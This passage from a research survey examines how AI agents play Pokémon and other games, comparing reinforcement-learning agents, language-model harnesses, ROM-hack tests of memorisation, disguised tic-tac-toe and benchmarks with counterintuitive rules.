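The rewards for events contain the most specific knowledge of the game. They guide the agent through the plot, but it had to learn for itself which buttons to press to move, fight and get through Mt. Moon.

The parts that the researchers skipped are also hard to learn. In 2026, Mudireddy and Patibandla trained an agent to leave the player's house, reach the tall grass outside town and win the first battle against the rival. Even for these opening tasks, they used detailed rewards and several mechanisms to stop the agent from walking in loops or repeatedly opening menus.

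### Finishing the game with scripts

In March 2025, the project's developers announced in a forum discussion that their agent had finished Pokémon Red. It used PPO and a network with fewer than 10 million parameters, far smaller than a modern language model. Training took between seven hours and a week, according to *The Environment*, part of the project's write-up.

The developers gave this agent much more help than Pleines and colleagues had. They worked out a route in advance, and started with a Pokémon that could learn Cut. They also wrote scripts that did the following for the agent:

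- supplied unlimited money and threw away unneeded items when the bag was full
- taught and used Surf
- taught Strength and solved the boulder puzzles
- used Flash, which lights up dark caves, and the Poké Flute, which wakes sleeping Pokémon that block the road
- blocked the exit from the Indigo Plateau, where the final battles take place

The developers had wanted to avoid scripts, but found that some steps depend on human intuition, such as knowing what an item does from its name. They eventually removed some of the help, including scripts that taught and used Cut and one that put a drink in the bag when the player entered the department store. The final agent could therefore get past the tree that had stopped the earlier one.

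The reinforcement-learning agent's success is hard to compare with a language model's, partly because its task did not include the boulder puzzles that delayed Claude Opus 4.6 for months. Battles also mattered less than one might expect. A participant in the discussion says the agent mostly tries menu options and picks attacks that do damage, and doubts that anyone could call it good at battling.

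Another participant objected that the rewards "smuggle in" outside knowledge, especially for the long storyline about the criminal gang Team Rocket. Someone replied by asking how much outside knowledge a language model would bring in if it replaced those rewards. Someone else asked what the agents had done before key areas earned an extra reward, and was told that too few copies of the agent had spent time in the gang's hideout. The others wandered around collecting other rewards or fought wild Pokémon in a tower elsewhere. The knowledge that the agents had to go to the hideout would come from people who had already played the game, whether a hand-written reward or a language model sent them there.

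### Learning by predicting what happens next

An agent can learn some things about a game without rewards. Downing (2026), in *Developer trains a small AI on a single RTX 3080 Ti*, describes a model that learned what each button does in Pokémon Red by predicting what would happen next. It was small enough to train on a gaming PC's graphics card. Prediction suits this problem because every button press is an example to learn from, even when the player makes no progress. But learning what the buttons do isn't enough for an agent to learn what it has to do in the game, such as find a ship's captain.

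Campese and Moschitti, in *From Offline Trajectories to Online Adaptation*, combined prediction with reinforcement learning. They first trained a network on recorded play to build a compact description of the screen and the game's memory, then froze it and used PPO to train an agent on its output. Across 48 starting points not seen in training, the agent earned two to eight times as much reward as agents with a general-purpose image network, a randomly initialised one, or one that kept changing during training. A version that started from the general-purpose image network earned an average reward of 4.48, about the same as DreamerV3's 4.19.

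### Metamon: learning to battle from replays

People also play Pokémon competitively, with two players each designing a team and battling the other's. Most play on Pokémon Showdown, a website that reproduces the battle rules of each generation of the games. Each turn, both players secretly choose either an attack or a switch to another Pokémon. They don't know all of the opponent's moves, so they have to infer the rest during the battle.

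In *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained agents called Metamon on replays of battles that people had saved on the site since 2014. The replays show only what a spectator saw, so the researchers had to reconstruct what each player knew. They simulated each battle, filled in the hidden parts of the teams using statistics on what people usually play, and discarded ambiguous cases. This left more than 475,000 battles, or about 950,000 records, each from one player's point of view.

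Metamon learned from these records by offline reinforcement learning, which uses stored experience instead of new play. This method trains a network to predict what players did, but can give more weight to choices that led to higher rewards, whereas pure imitation would copy good and bad players alike. The network, which had up to 200 million parameters, received the whole battle so far and could use it to infer the opponent's team and habits. It chose each move without searching through possible futures.

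After learning from records of human battles, the largest agent had an estimated 41–58% chance of beating a randomly chosen player, depending on the game generation. The researchers then added battles between their agents to the training data, often with deliberately unusual teams. This raised the estimates to 64–80% and put the best agents in the top 10% of active players. The best human players score 74–90% on the same measure. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports that a December 2025 version of Metamon scored 82% in the first generation and 71% in the ninth.

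Metamon read no strategy guides, but it learned from replays of games played by people who had read or written them. Like the Minecraft videos that trained Video PreTraining, the replays contain human knowledge in the form of actions, so the agent did not learn from scratch. For example, it may learn that players usually switch Pokémon when they face a certain opponent, without reading an explanation.

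### PokéChamp: a language model inside a search

PokéChamp combines a language model with minimax search, a method from chess programs. For each possible move *a*, a minimax program considers every reply *b* and estimates the value *V(a, b)* of the resulting position. It then chooses the move with the highest min_b V(a, b), which is the move's value if the opponent makes the best reply.

Suppose one move leads to a 90% or a 20% chance of winning, depending on the opponent's reply, while another leads to 60% or 50%. Minimax chooses the second because its worst case is 50% rather than 20%. Looking further ahead quickly produces too many positions to search, so PokéChamp stops after a limited number of turns and uses the language model to evaluate the position. It gives the model a text description of the battle and statistics on the moves and abilities that people usually give each Pokémon.

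The language model needs no training on battles for this. It can use what it recalls about Pokémon, and the search does some of the planning. Karten and colleagues extended the system to work with many models. Among those they tested in the ninth generation, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first and GPT-5.2 second, although GPT-5.2 wrote about 80 times as much text per turn. GPT-5.2 cost $1.25 per battle, and Gemini cost 7 cents.

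### Battles in the PokéAgent Challenge

The developers of Metamon and PokéChamp organised the PokéAgent Challenge, a contest at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. More than 100 teams entered its two tracks, one for battles and one for playing through the start of Pokémon Emerald.

Specialised systems did best in the battles. Of the 16 places in the final tournaments, 13 went to teams that had built on Metamon's public agents. PA-Agent, one of these, won the final of the first-generation tournament by 50 battles to 28. Its training data consisted only of human replays at first, but their share fell to 10% over six rounds as battles between agents were added.

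FoulPlay won the ninth-generation final 50–14 without learning from rewards. It searches ten or more turns ahead along promising lines and draws on a large collection of teams from forums, replays and usage statistics. It also makes deductions during the battle, such as narrowing down an attacker's strength from the damage it deals. FoulPlay relies heavily on facts about Pokémon, but its programmer built in a procedure for using them on every turn, as AutoAscend's developers did for NetHack.

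The contest's time limits hurt language models more than the other systems. Agents that ran short of time often switched to a simpler method, and some lost because the clock ran out. The organisers have since added a leaderboard with almost unlimited time. They still describe specialised agents as far ahead of language models in battles.

### Racing to the first gym in Emerald

On the second track, agents had to beat the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald as quickly as possible, passing 15 milestones on the way. The game kept running while they thought. Of the 22 teams with valid entries, six finished. These are four of them, with two human times for comparison:

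| Player | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | – | 18 min |
| Heatz | Language model writes programs, then reinforcement learning | 40 min |
| Hamburg PokéRunners | Reinforcement learning | 1 h 15 min |
| Average person | – | 1 h 22 min |
| Anthonys | Language model with a path-finding program | 1 h 29 min |
| Deepest | Language model with a guidebook and tools | 2 h 4 min |

The Hamburg agent was a specialist, but it also received human knowledge through its rewards. Its developers rewarded milestones, new locations, badges, money, healing, levels and damaging attacks. They also tried penalties, such as one for each step, but the agent then avoided risks and stopped progressing.

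Deepest came fifth by time but took the fewest steps, 649 against 1,608 for Heatz. Its team gave the model a guidebook with advice such as choosing Mudkip, a water-type Pokémon, for the fight against the rock-type gym leader. The team also supplied pictures of buildings that are hard to recognise. A step could include several button presses, so fewer steps may not mean a shorter route. But the low count suggests that slow responses, more than poor choices, kept Deepest behind the leaders.

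Karten and colleagues report that leading models made almost no progress without a harness. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. Models also struggled in harnesses designed for programming, even when they succeeded in the organisers' harness. That harness had path-finding, long-term memory and separate copies of the model for battles, puzzles and checking progress. Claude Fable 5 has since finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone, so newer models can manage with much less help, at least when the game doesn't have to run in real time.

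### Scripted policy distillation

Heatz's winning method, scripted policy distillation, used a language model to prepare the task for a reinforcement-learning agent. It had three stages:

1. A language model divided the task into smaller goals and wrote a test for each one, which a program could use to check whether the agent had reached it.
2. The model wrote a program for reaching each goal. When a program failed, the model read a short log and revised either the program or the goal. The programs could also ask a small vision model about the screen.
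3. A neural network learned to imitate the successful programs, then improved through reinforcement learning. At first, it followed the programs' choices in 10% of its actions during practice. This share gradually fell to zero.

The programs gave the network examples of success before it had to explore by itself, so it could start from a working solution and look for faster ones. The trained network also ran faster than the programs and found shortcuts they lacked, including shorter routes, quicker use of menus and ways to avoid unnecessary battles.

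In Minecraft and Pokémon Red, people had written the list of intermediate goals. For Pokémon Emerald, a language model wrote it, perhaps partly from what it recalled about the game. But the contest's official milestones also described the route, so the result doesn't show how much the model remembered. An experimenter could test this by giving the model only the final goal and comparing its list with one it writes for a game that few guides describe.

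### Does knowing Pokémon make a good player?

Karten and colleagues argue that knowing facts about Pokémon is very different from making good decisions over many turns. Language models' training data covers types, damage formulas and popular teams, but in a battle the models have to apply this knowledge while the opponent hides information and reacts to their choices. The organisers therefore regard battles as a test of something new, despite the large amount of Pokémon material in the training data.

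Several results support the first part of this argument. PokéChamp's harness describes the position and supplies usage statistics, so missing basic facts are unlikely to explain all of the gap between language models and specialists. Weaker models also tended to "panic" after a small mistake and keep making mistakes until they lost winnable battles. In Emerald, the same models, with the same pretraining, did well in one harness and badly in another.

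When the organisers let their Emerald agent consult wikis, it sometimes did worse because it found contradictory information or applied advice for another version of the game. They removed wiki access from their standard agent. Facts a model recalls can also come from another version, as when Gemini searched Pokémon Blue for Tea, an item that isn't in that game.

The comparison with Metamon doesn't show whether language models lose because they lack facts or because they make poor decisions, though. Metamon learned from a vast number of battles both what players tend to do and how to respond. Some of its advantage may come from detailed knowledge missing from guides, such as how often players switch in a particular situation. A better test would compare one language model's results with and without a complete sheet of relevant facts on every turn. If it kept losing with the sheet, poor decisions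 would be the likelier cause.

The organisers also argue that battles reward adaptation over memorisation because popular strategies keep changing. This is less convincing for the early generations of the game. Grigsby and colleagues trained on replays from as far back as 2014, assuming that their teams and playing styles were close enough to today's, particularly in those generations, where players have had decades to refine their strategies. An agent that memorised those strategies could still benefit.

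Recall can help even more in Emerald, because the towns and the story never change. For example, Deepest's guidebook gave the location where the model meets its rival, a detail that a model could also recall from a walkthrough.

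## Fan-made Pokémon games that few guides describe

A ROM hack can serve as the game that few guides describe in a matched comparison. Fans make these hacks by rewriting the maps, text, characters and graphics in an official game's program, while the engine, buttons and menus stay the same. Someone who has played Pokémon still knows how to heal a team or buy a potion, but doesn't know where the first gym is or how to open the road to it.

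Ashok and colleagues chose two hacks for *GameBoyWorlds*, both made mainly by a developer known as Koolboyman. Pokémon Brown is a modified version of Red. It still has a professor, a rival, eight gyms and the criminal gang Team Rocket, and its graphics look the same, but all the towns, routes and caves are new. Pokémon Prism modifies Crystal in the same way.

The hacks also change some rules. Brown adds a Wood type and moves some existing Pokémon into it, so what a model remembers about which attacks work on them can be wrong. Prism adds two types, Gas and Sound. In some areas of Prism, the player walks around as one of their own Pokémon, which never happens in Crystal.

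### A quiz on four games

Ashok and colleagues first measured what models already know about the four games. They wrote 100 short questions about each game, covering facts a player needs to advance, such as what triggers an event, who hands over an item and which places connect. They left out optional content and strategy. The questions on Brown came from a playthrough and the notes made during it, and the rest came from walkthroughs.

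Each model received one question at a time, with only the name of the game, and could not search the web. People marked the answers, and only fully correct ones counted:

| Game | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (official) | 100% | 97% | 92% | 60% |
| Brown (hack of Red) | 29% | 8% | 13% | 8% |
| Crystal (official) | 100% | 93% | 94% | 61% |
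| Prism (hack of Crystal) | 29% | 16% | 15% | 16% |

These drops are too large to be due to chance, and they don't depend on who marked the answers. When a language model marked them, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 90% on each official game but 13% on Brown and 19% on Prism.

Most of the models also scored closer together on the hacks. The gap between the best and worst models was 39.5 percentage points on the two official games combined, but 17 on the two hacks. Gemma scored more than 30 points below Claude Opus 5 and Gemini on the official games, yet all three were within two points of one another on the hacks. Ashok and colleagues infer that much of the difference between models on the official games reflects how much each model has memorised about those games.

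This doesn't hold for every pair of models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5 points higher than Claude Opus 5 on the official games, where both were near the maximum, and 17 points higher on the hacks. Its training data may have included more about the hacks, or it may be better at guessing.

Some of the answers are easy to guess. In a question about Prism, the player has to collect something to light a fireplace, and the answer is firewood. In a question about Brown, which is set in a region called Rijon, the player has to go through a named tunnel, and the answer is Rijon Tunnel. The scores may therefore overstate the models' already limited knowledge of the hacks.

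However, the questions on Brown may be harder than those on Red. Naming the badge that the first gym leader awards takes two words, while one of the questions on Brown requires the model to describe what happens when the player first enters a certain town. Such differences could account for a few points, but hardly for a fall from 97% to 8%.

### Playing Red and Brown

Ashok and colleagues then built an agent that used Gemini 3.6 Flash to play the four games. That model was not in the quiz, but the related Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did well on questions about Red and poorly on those about Brown, and Gemini 3.6 Flash probably would too.

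The agent sees only the screen. When a new kind of tile first appears, the model labels it, for example as ground, water or a door. An ordinary program uses these labels to work out where the character can walk and to find the shortest path, so the model has to choose a destination but not count steps. The agent also keeps a list of goals, a store of facts, a map of the places it has visited and a notepad. The list of goals starts with only what the researchers considered standard for the series: get a first Pokémon, reach and beat eight gyms, and become Champion.

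In Red, after seeing a single frame, the agent set itself the goal of triggering Professor Oak's scene by trying to leave Pallet Town, where the game begins. Within 100 rounds, it triggered the scene, chose a Pokémon, beat its rival, walked to Viridian City, collected Oak's Parcel and returned to the professor's laboratory. It got stuck there because its long-term memory failed and it kept trying to choose a first Pokémon, although it already had one.

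In Brown, the agent left the player's house, went into other houses and talked to the people inside. To get a first Pokémon, the player has to walk south to the next town, where a professor appears. The agent did not try to leave the starting town in its first 100 steps, and after that it got caught in a loop. Similarly, in the other pair of games, the agent soon got its first Pokémon in Crystal but never got one in Prism.

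The goal of triggering Oak's scene is clear evidence of recall, because the agent could not have inferred it from one frame of the game. The runs are weaker evidence of how much that recall helps over a whole game. *GameBoyWorlds* divides each hack into ten milestones: the first Pokémon, the eight badges and the final victory. The agent reached one milestone in Red and none in Brown. The whole difference came from the opening minutes, and the agent could have made up much of it by walking south. Ashok and colleagues describe one playthrough of each game, and in another attempt at Brown the agent might have wandered out of town by chance.

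The agent's map should also have helped, because it tracks places with few known exits for the agent to explore when it doesn't know where to go. The agent could do without this help in Red because it remembered its destination, but it needed the help in Brown, and the map didn't draw its attention to an unexplored exit. The gap between the two games therefore depends on how well the agent explores as well as on what it remembers, and a better explorer might do almost equally well in both.

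Familiarity with the series may even have held the agent back. In Red and Crystal, the professor's laboratory is in the player's home town, so someone who knows those games has good reason to search every building there, but this search wastes time in Brown.

### Short tasks and home-made guides

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue a year before this newer Gemini model failed to reach the first gym. Ashok and colleagues attribute such differences to the harness. The harness in *Gemini 2.5* supplied a map and data from the game's memory, whereas the *GameBoyWorlds* agent had to build its map from the screen alone.

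The other half of *GameBoyWorlds* tests how well models read the screen and use the buttons. It has 500 short tasks in ten Game Boy games, including Red and Crystal. The agent might have to read a sign, fish for a Pokémon or defeat an enemy with a bomb, and it has 75 steps for each task. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, completing 49.3% of the tasks. The models were fairly good at using menus but often failed to walk up to an object and face it. Gemma 4 31B, which answered 60% of the quiz questions on Red correctly, completed 38.8% of the tasks in that game. Many of the tasks depend on seeing exactly where the character is standing, so even perfect knowledge of the plot would help little with them.

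Ashok and colleagues tested smaller, cheaper models such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so they go too far in concluding that even the leading models cannot play through games like Pokémon without human-built aids. Claude Fable 5 had already finished FireRed from screenshots.

An agent that plays a game without a guide could try to write one. Ashok and colleagues used Gemma to test this and two other ways of learning from play. The agents could practise in the first game of each series, without guides, demonstrations or rewards designed for that game. The researchers then tested them on tasks from that game and a later one in the series.

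To find material for the guides, they trained a separate reinforcement-learning agent to look for unfamiliar screens. For each new screen *z*, it received the reward

1 − max_i sim(z, z_i)

where the *z_i* are compressed versions of the screens it had already seen and "sim" measures how alike two screens are. A screen identical to an earlier one earned nothing. Gemma then looked at the stretches of play that had earned the most, worked out what the player had done in them, and wrote down any lesson that wasn't obvious. When it later attempted a task, it received the lessons that seemed relevant.

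With these guides, Gemma's average success rate rose only from 40.7% to 41.5%. In one Bomberman game it rose from 72% to 88%, but in Pokémon Crystal it fell by about a sixth. The other two methods lowered the average. One used a world model to predict the screen after each button press, but the predictions were too inaccurate to be useful. In the other, the model generated its own tasks, practised them and learned from the attempts it labelled successful, and its success rate fell to 22.6%. The researchers suspect that it often labelled attempts incorrectly.

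The published examples from the guide to Red read more like a manual than a walkthrough. They explain how to view a Pokémon's statistics and how to select the command to run from a battle. The agent in Brown would not have learned from this kind of advice that it should walk south.

### Claude Fable 5 in Team Rocket Edition

Qingze Hu's pair of runs uses a stronger model and goes on for longer. After Claude Fable 5 had won the first badge in FireRed, Hu had the same model play Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a Spanish ROM hack, in a Chinese fan translation. The player is a new recruit to the gang instead of its opponent. As before, the model saw one screenshot and its own notes each turn, and Hu stopped the run after 2,000 turns. *The Brave Wanderer* compares the two:

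| | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Furthest point | First badge, then Route 3 | Middle of the first mission |
| Time a person would need (Hu's estimate) | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Duration of the run | 6 h 45 min | 8 h 43 min |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Output in tokens (short pieces of text) | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Uses of the word "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
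| Repeated frames | 8% | 11% |

Going by Hu's estimates of human playing time, Fable 5 got about three times as far in FireRed as in the hack, though the ratio could be anywhere from 2.5 to 4.5 given the ranges of the two estimates. Hu also reports that Fable 5 completed 10% of the main story in FireRed and 1% in the hack. This tenfold gap is larger mostly because the hack is much longer.

The harness cannot detect when the character walks into a wall, so Hu instead counted how often the model used the word "blocked". The count rose to 3.4 times its earlier value, but the model also wrote 80% more text, so it used the word about 1.9 times as often relative to the amount of text. This still suggests more trouble with walls and dead ends, but a smaller increase than the raw count suggests.

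The share of repeated frames hardly changed, so Fable 5 was not simply stuck in one place. It also updated its notes about as often as in FireRed (66 times versus 68). It lost a battle against another recruit, wrote a plan for a rematch and won. But it did not know where things were. At turn 456, it stood in front of a building with a red roof and a ball emblem, remarked that it looked like a Pokémon Center, and walked on. At turn 1,570, it noted that a quest character was waiting in the island's Pokémon Center, but it went back to the gang's base instead. Near the end of the run, it was still guessing where the Center was.

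This episode suggests one way recall helps in the official games. A player who remembers how the towns of FireRed connect can make do with a poor map. In an unfamiliar place, the agent has to build the map itself, which Fable 5 tried to do with written notes about entrances and corridors. The *GameBoyWorlds* agent had a similar problem in Brown. Both agents understood what kind of game they were playing but couldn't work out where to go.

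Hu describes Fable 5 as having no knowledge of the hack, which overstates the difference between the games. The model recognised the Pokémon Center because such buildings look much the same throughout the series. The gang's base is a warehouse from FireRed, and Fable 5 correctly recalled that the original has doors with passwords. Its knowledge of how battles work also carried over. The comparison can therefore measure only the value of knowing a game's story and most of its maps. Hu assumes that the hack is practically absent from Fable 5's training data. That is plausible for such an obscure game, but a quiz like the one in *GameBoyWorlds* would have been an easy way to check.

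### Harder maps and a changed harness

Team Rocket Edition may simply be harder than FireRed. FireRed opens in a small town with a few houses, and Hu concedes that the hack's warehouse is much harder to navigate. Fable 5 also got lost in Pokémon Crystal, a well-known game, and never got past the first route in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. If Crystal had been the only official game Hu tested, the hack would have looked easy by comparison.

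Each game also had only one long run, so another pair of runs might show a much larger or smaller gap.

The harness may also have changed. *The Brave Wanderer* treats it as unchanged, but Hu had revised it after the FireRed run. The original prompt specified what the model should record in its notes, and Hu explains in *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness* that this still meant making decisions for the model. Hu changed the rule to let the model choose what to record, and removed the advice to press no more than five buttons at a time.

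Fable 5 played Pokémon Sapphire, an official game from 2002, with these changes. Hu reports in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* that it won the first badge at about turn 1,110, nearly 700 turns sooner than in FireRed. When the run ended at turn 2,000, it was about to fight the second gym leader. Hu credits the harness changes for the faster progress, because the model was the same and seemed to remember both games equally well. Before entering a forest, for example, the model predicted in its notes a fight with a gang and a scene with a researcher. It also believed throughout that it was playing Ruby, the sister game, which has nearly the same story.

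If the Team Rocket run used the revised harness, Sapphire is a better comparison than FireRed. The gap in progress is then even larger, because Fable 5 got further in Sapphire than in FireRed, but the gaps in effort are smaller. The hack run cost 21% more than the Sapphire run, which cost $93.87, and 54% more than the FireRed run. Fable 5 also wrote about a third more text in the hack than in Sapphire, and 80% more than in FireRed. Some of the extra thinking that Hu attributes to missing walkthroughs may therefore come from the revised harness's new rules for notes and buttons.

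*Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone* describes a run on the same copy of FireRed with a different model, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. After 1,999 turns, it was only halfway through Viridian Forest, a point that Fable 5 had reached after about 700. Kimi K3 could recall the outline of the story, predicting for example that a shop clerk would hand over Oak's Parcel, but not whether the laboratory was to the north or the south. This fits the idea that remembering the map matters more than remembering the plot.

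Kimi K3 may also be worse at reading the screen or keeping track of events. It once overwrote its notes and lost the record that it had already delivered the parcel, so it walked back to the first town, wasting a few hundred turns. The run shows that a model can fall behind by a factor of about three even in a famous game, roughly the gap Hu found between FireRed and the hack.

Hu has proposed a better test, in which Fable 5 would play FireRed with its towns and roads secretly rearranged. The graphics, characters and rules would stay the same, so a drop in performance would be easier to attribute to the model's reliance on a memorized map. Hu called this the next experiment in the series but has not yet published it. Wrong expectations could exaggerate the drop, as with the altered Minecraft recipes in Yu and Lu's test of ADAM. Repeating the test after telling the model that the map has changed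 would help separate the effect of wrong expectations from the effect of having no map in memory.

Hu also wondered why Fable 5 remembers FireRed so precisely, and whether Anthropic had given it extra training on Pokémon. A smaller model from Alibaba mixed up the starting Pokémon of two later generations when it tried to recall the three in FireRed. Hu suggested giving the same quiz to models from several companies, since equally good results would suggest that the knowledge came from public text. The quiz in *GameBoyWorlds* is close to this. It covered Red rather than FireRed and did not include Fable 5, but models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. Special training by one company isn't needed to explain such widespread knowledge, though Fable 5 may still have had some.

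## Games with changed names, odd rules or a missing manual

ROM hacks differ from the official games in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which missing piece of knowledge slows an agent down. Experiments with smaller games can change fewer things at once. Researchers have described a familiar game in unfamiliar words, written games whose rules defy common sense, and taken away a game's manual.

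### Tic-tac-toe in disguise

To test whether an agent relies on recognising a famous game, an experimenter can change the names and the presentation and leave the game itself alone. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, did this with tic-tac-toe, where two players take turns marking squares on a three-by-three grid and the first to get three in a row wins. They wrote four disguised versions:

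- Hidden keeps the grid but leaves out the game's name and replaces X and O with B and W.
- In Magic Square, the players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9. The first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins.
- Magic Square +5 raises every number by 5, so the players choose from 6 to 14 and need a total of 30.
- In the river story, each player tries to cross a river of width 15 in exactly three jumps. Each jump length from 1 to 9 is available only once.

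The number games are the same as tic-tac-toe because the numbers fit into a magic square, in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

| 2 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

In a 3×3 magic square with 2, 7 and 6 in the top row, every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three different numbers from 1 to 9 do. Claiming 5 is therefore the same as taking the centre square in tic-tac-toe. A player who holds 2 and 7 threatens to complete the top row, so the opponent has to claim 6.

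Nine models played 100 games of each version against a program that never makes a mistake. The scores are the percentage of moves that were as good as any available, leaving out positions where every move was equally good:

| Model | Original | Hidden | Magic Square | Magic Square +5 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 87.1 | 88.8 | 78.5 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 95.0 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 70.3 |
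| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 77.9 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2 | 92.3 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 95.6 | 100 | 98.6 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7 | 98.2 | 100 | 93.7 | 95.9 |

New names alone made almost no difference. Every model did at least as well in Magic Square as in the original, perhaps because the models had also seen magic squares, a well-known puzzle, in training. No disguise hurt every model. The river story caused the largest drops, but only for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5.

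The models often recognised the game despite the disguises. Summaries of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning mentioned tic-tac-toe for 98% of its moves in the river story and at least 83% in every other version. A model that recognises the game can use what it remembers about it, so Rada and Lisý accept that the disguises do not cleanly separate reasoning from recall.

They still argue that faulty memory does not explain the models' mistakes, because if it did, a model should play worse when it fails to recognise the game. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only 26% of its reasoning summaries for Magic Square +5, yet 99.1% of its moves were right. But a model can recognise a game without naming it. GPT-5.4, for example, named tic-tac-toe less often in Hidden (49%) than in the river story (71%), although Hidden looks much more like the original. Tic-tac-toe is also small enough for a model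 to work out a good move without remembering anything, which would be far harder in NetHack.

The disguises made the models write more. GPT-5.4 wrote about 800 tokens per move in the original game and 3,600 in the river story. Gemini 3.1 Pro played perfectly in both but wrote two and a half times as much in the story. The disguises might therefore have lowered the scores more under a strict time limit.

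One result from the undisguised game hints that GPT-OSS 120B was relying on recall. It made an illegal or unreadable move in 8 of 100 games against the perfect opponent, but in 23 against a weaker one. Rada and Lisý suggest that the weaker opponent's mistakes led to positions that appear less often in training data. No other model clearly showed this pattern.

A larger set of games gave similar results. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) describes a test in which models read the formal rules of 35 games and had to work out the state of play several moves later. Replacing the terms in the rules lowered accuracy only slightly. Dictionary words lowered it more than random strings or labels such as "term1" did, probably because the words' usual meanings conflicted with their roles in the game.

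### Stealing lunch to get promoted

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with hidden rules, some of which deliberately contradict common sense. The games are new, so agents cannot have memorised a walkthrough. In one game, SynergyCorp, the player has 30 actions to win promotions from a series of bosses, and gains by stealing a colleague's lunch but not by working hard. Different types of boss like different things, and the player can learn to infer a boss's type from details of the desk.

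Each agent played five episodes in a row. The bosses changed between episodes, but the rules stayed the same. These are the results as a percentage of the best possible score, averaged over three runs for each agent:

| Player | Average episode | Best episode | When the best episode came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66.6 | 81.8 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.1 | 86.1 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 56.1 | 91.7 | 5 |
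| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.6 | 27.3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5, no memory of earlier episodes | 15.2 | 23.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.4 | 16.1 | 4 |
| Best human player | 44.5 | 91.2 | 5 |

The scores show how long an agent took to find a good strategy, but not when it first gave up on hard work. Li and colleagues' averages imply that Opus 5 scored about 23% in the first episode, at least 45% in the second and 86% in the fifth. It was still improving when the test ended. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5 Mini never found a good strategy. The version of Opus 5 without memory, which also had a simpler harness, did not improve over the five episodes, so the later bosses were probably not much easier.

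A low first score may have causes other than the agent's assumption that hard work pays, because SynergyCorp has many other rules. Repeating an action makes it less effective, some bosses change their preferences halfway to a promotion, and stealing lunch and then using buzzwords earns a bonus. None of the agents whose records the researchers examined for rule discovery showed that it had fully worked out the bonus. The game also lists the available actions, so an agent that sees "steal lunch" may suspect a joke from the start. To isolate the effect of contradicting the agent's expectations, the researchers would need a second version with equally complicated rules in which hard work does earn promotion.

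Agents could apply what they learned about one set of bosses to the next. In the tenth episode of a longer run, three agents met the same new bosses. Opus 5 had learned which desk details go with which preferences, so it often chose an effective action immediately and scored 137 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash used one action to test each boss and scored 84. Sonnet 5 worked out each boss's preferences from scratch and scored 67.

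Li and colleagues tested transfer by having models replay a game either unchanged or with changes to its characters, menus or other details. Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per episode when the game stayed the same and by 2.2 when details changed. Opus 5 improved by 4.1 and 3.5 points, respectively. This suggests that a larger share of what Sonnet 5 learned than of what Opus 5 learned applied only to one version of a game.

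In another game, Poisoner, the player serves dishes to a king whose tastes stay the same while the menu changes. In three of five episodes, one GPT-5 Mini agent served the first dish on the menu at every banquet, although the king had rejected dishes in that position before. Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted and worked out that sourness did not matter.

Agents can also learn something false during play and retain it. In GemForge, where players combine ingredients to make gems, one harness rewrote its agent's instructions after each episode. After one combination failed, the new instructions ruled out a whole class of combinations, including one that would have worked. Keeping a full record of earlier episodes avoids this problem because the agent can recheck the evidence. With Kimi K3, full records raised the average score across all 20 games from 31.9 to 48.0. With Opus 5,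 however, rewriting the instructions scored slightly higher than keeping full records (51.3 against 48.2).

The gap between knowing a rule and acting on it also appeared with rules the agent had just discovered. In Haunted Inn, Opus 5 correctly stated which guests could not stay in which rooms, but it filled the rooms in an order that left no safe room for a later guest. In the next episode, it kept suitable rooms free.

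People also found these games hard. Li and colleagues report that the best of the 21 to 30 people who played each game outscored the agents, with an average best-episode score of 84.3 against 81.8 for the strongest agent. The average for all players was 43.6, lower than almost every agent's.

### Defusing a bomb without the manual

In the 2015 game Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes, one player sees a bomb covered in puzzles, and the other has the manual for defusing it but cannot see the bomb. The rules are arbitrary, so knowledge of real bombs does not help. However, the manual is online, so a model may have learned it during pretraining.

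Parekh, McCallum and colleagues (2026), in *GPTNT*, measured this by letting a single model handle the bomb with and without the manual. They used bombs with one puzzle each, ten for each of 11 puzzle types, and stopped the clock while the model was thinking. The models solved the following shares:

| Model | With the manual | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 23.6% |
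| Qwen3.5 27B | 24.5% | 11.8% |
| InternVL 3.5 38B | 13.6% | 10.9% |
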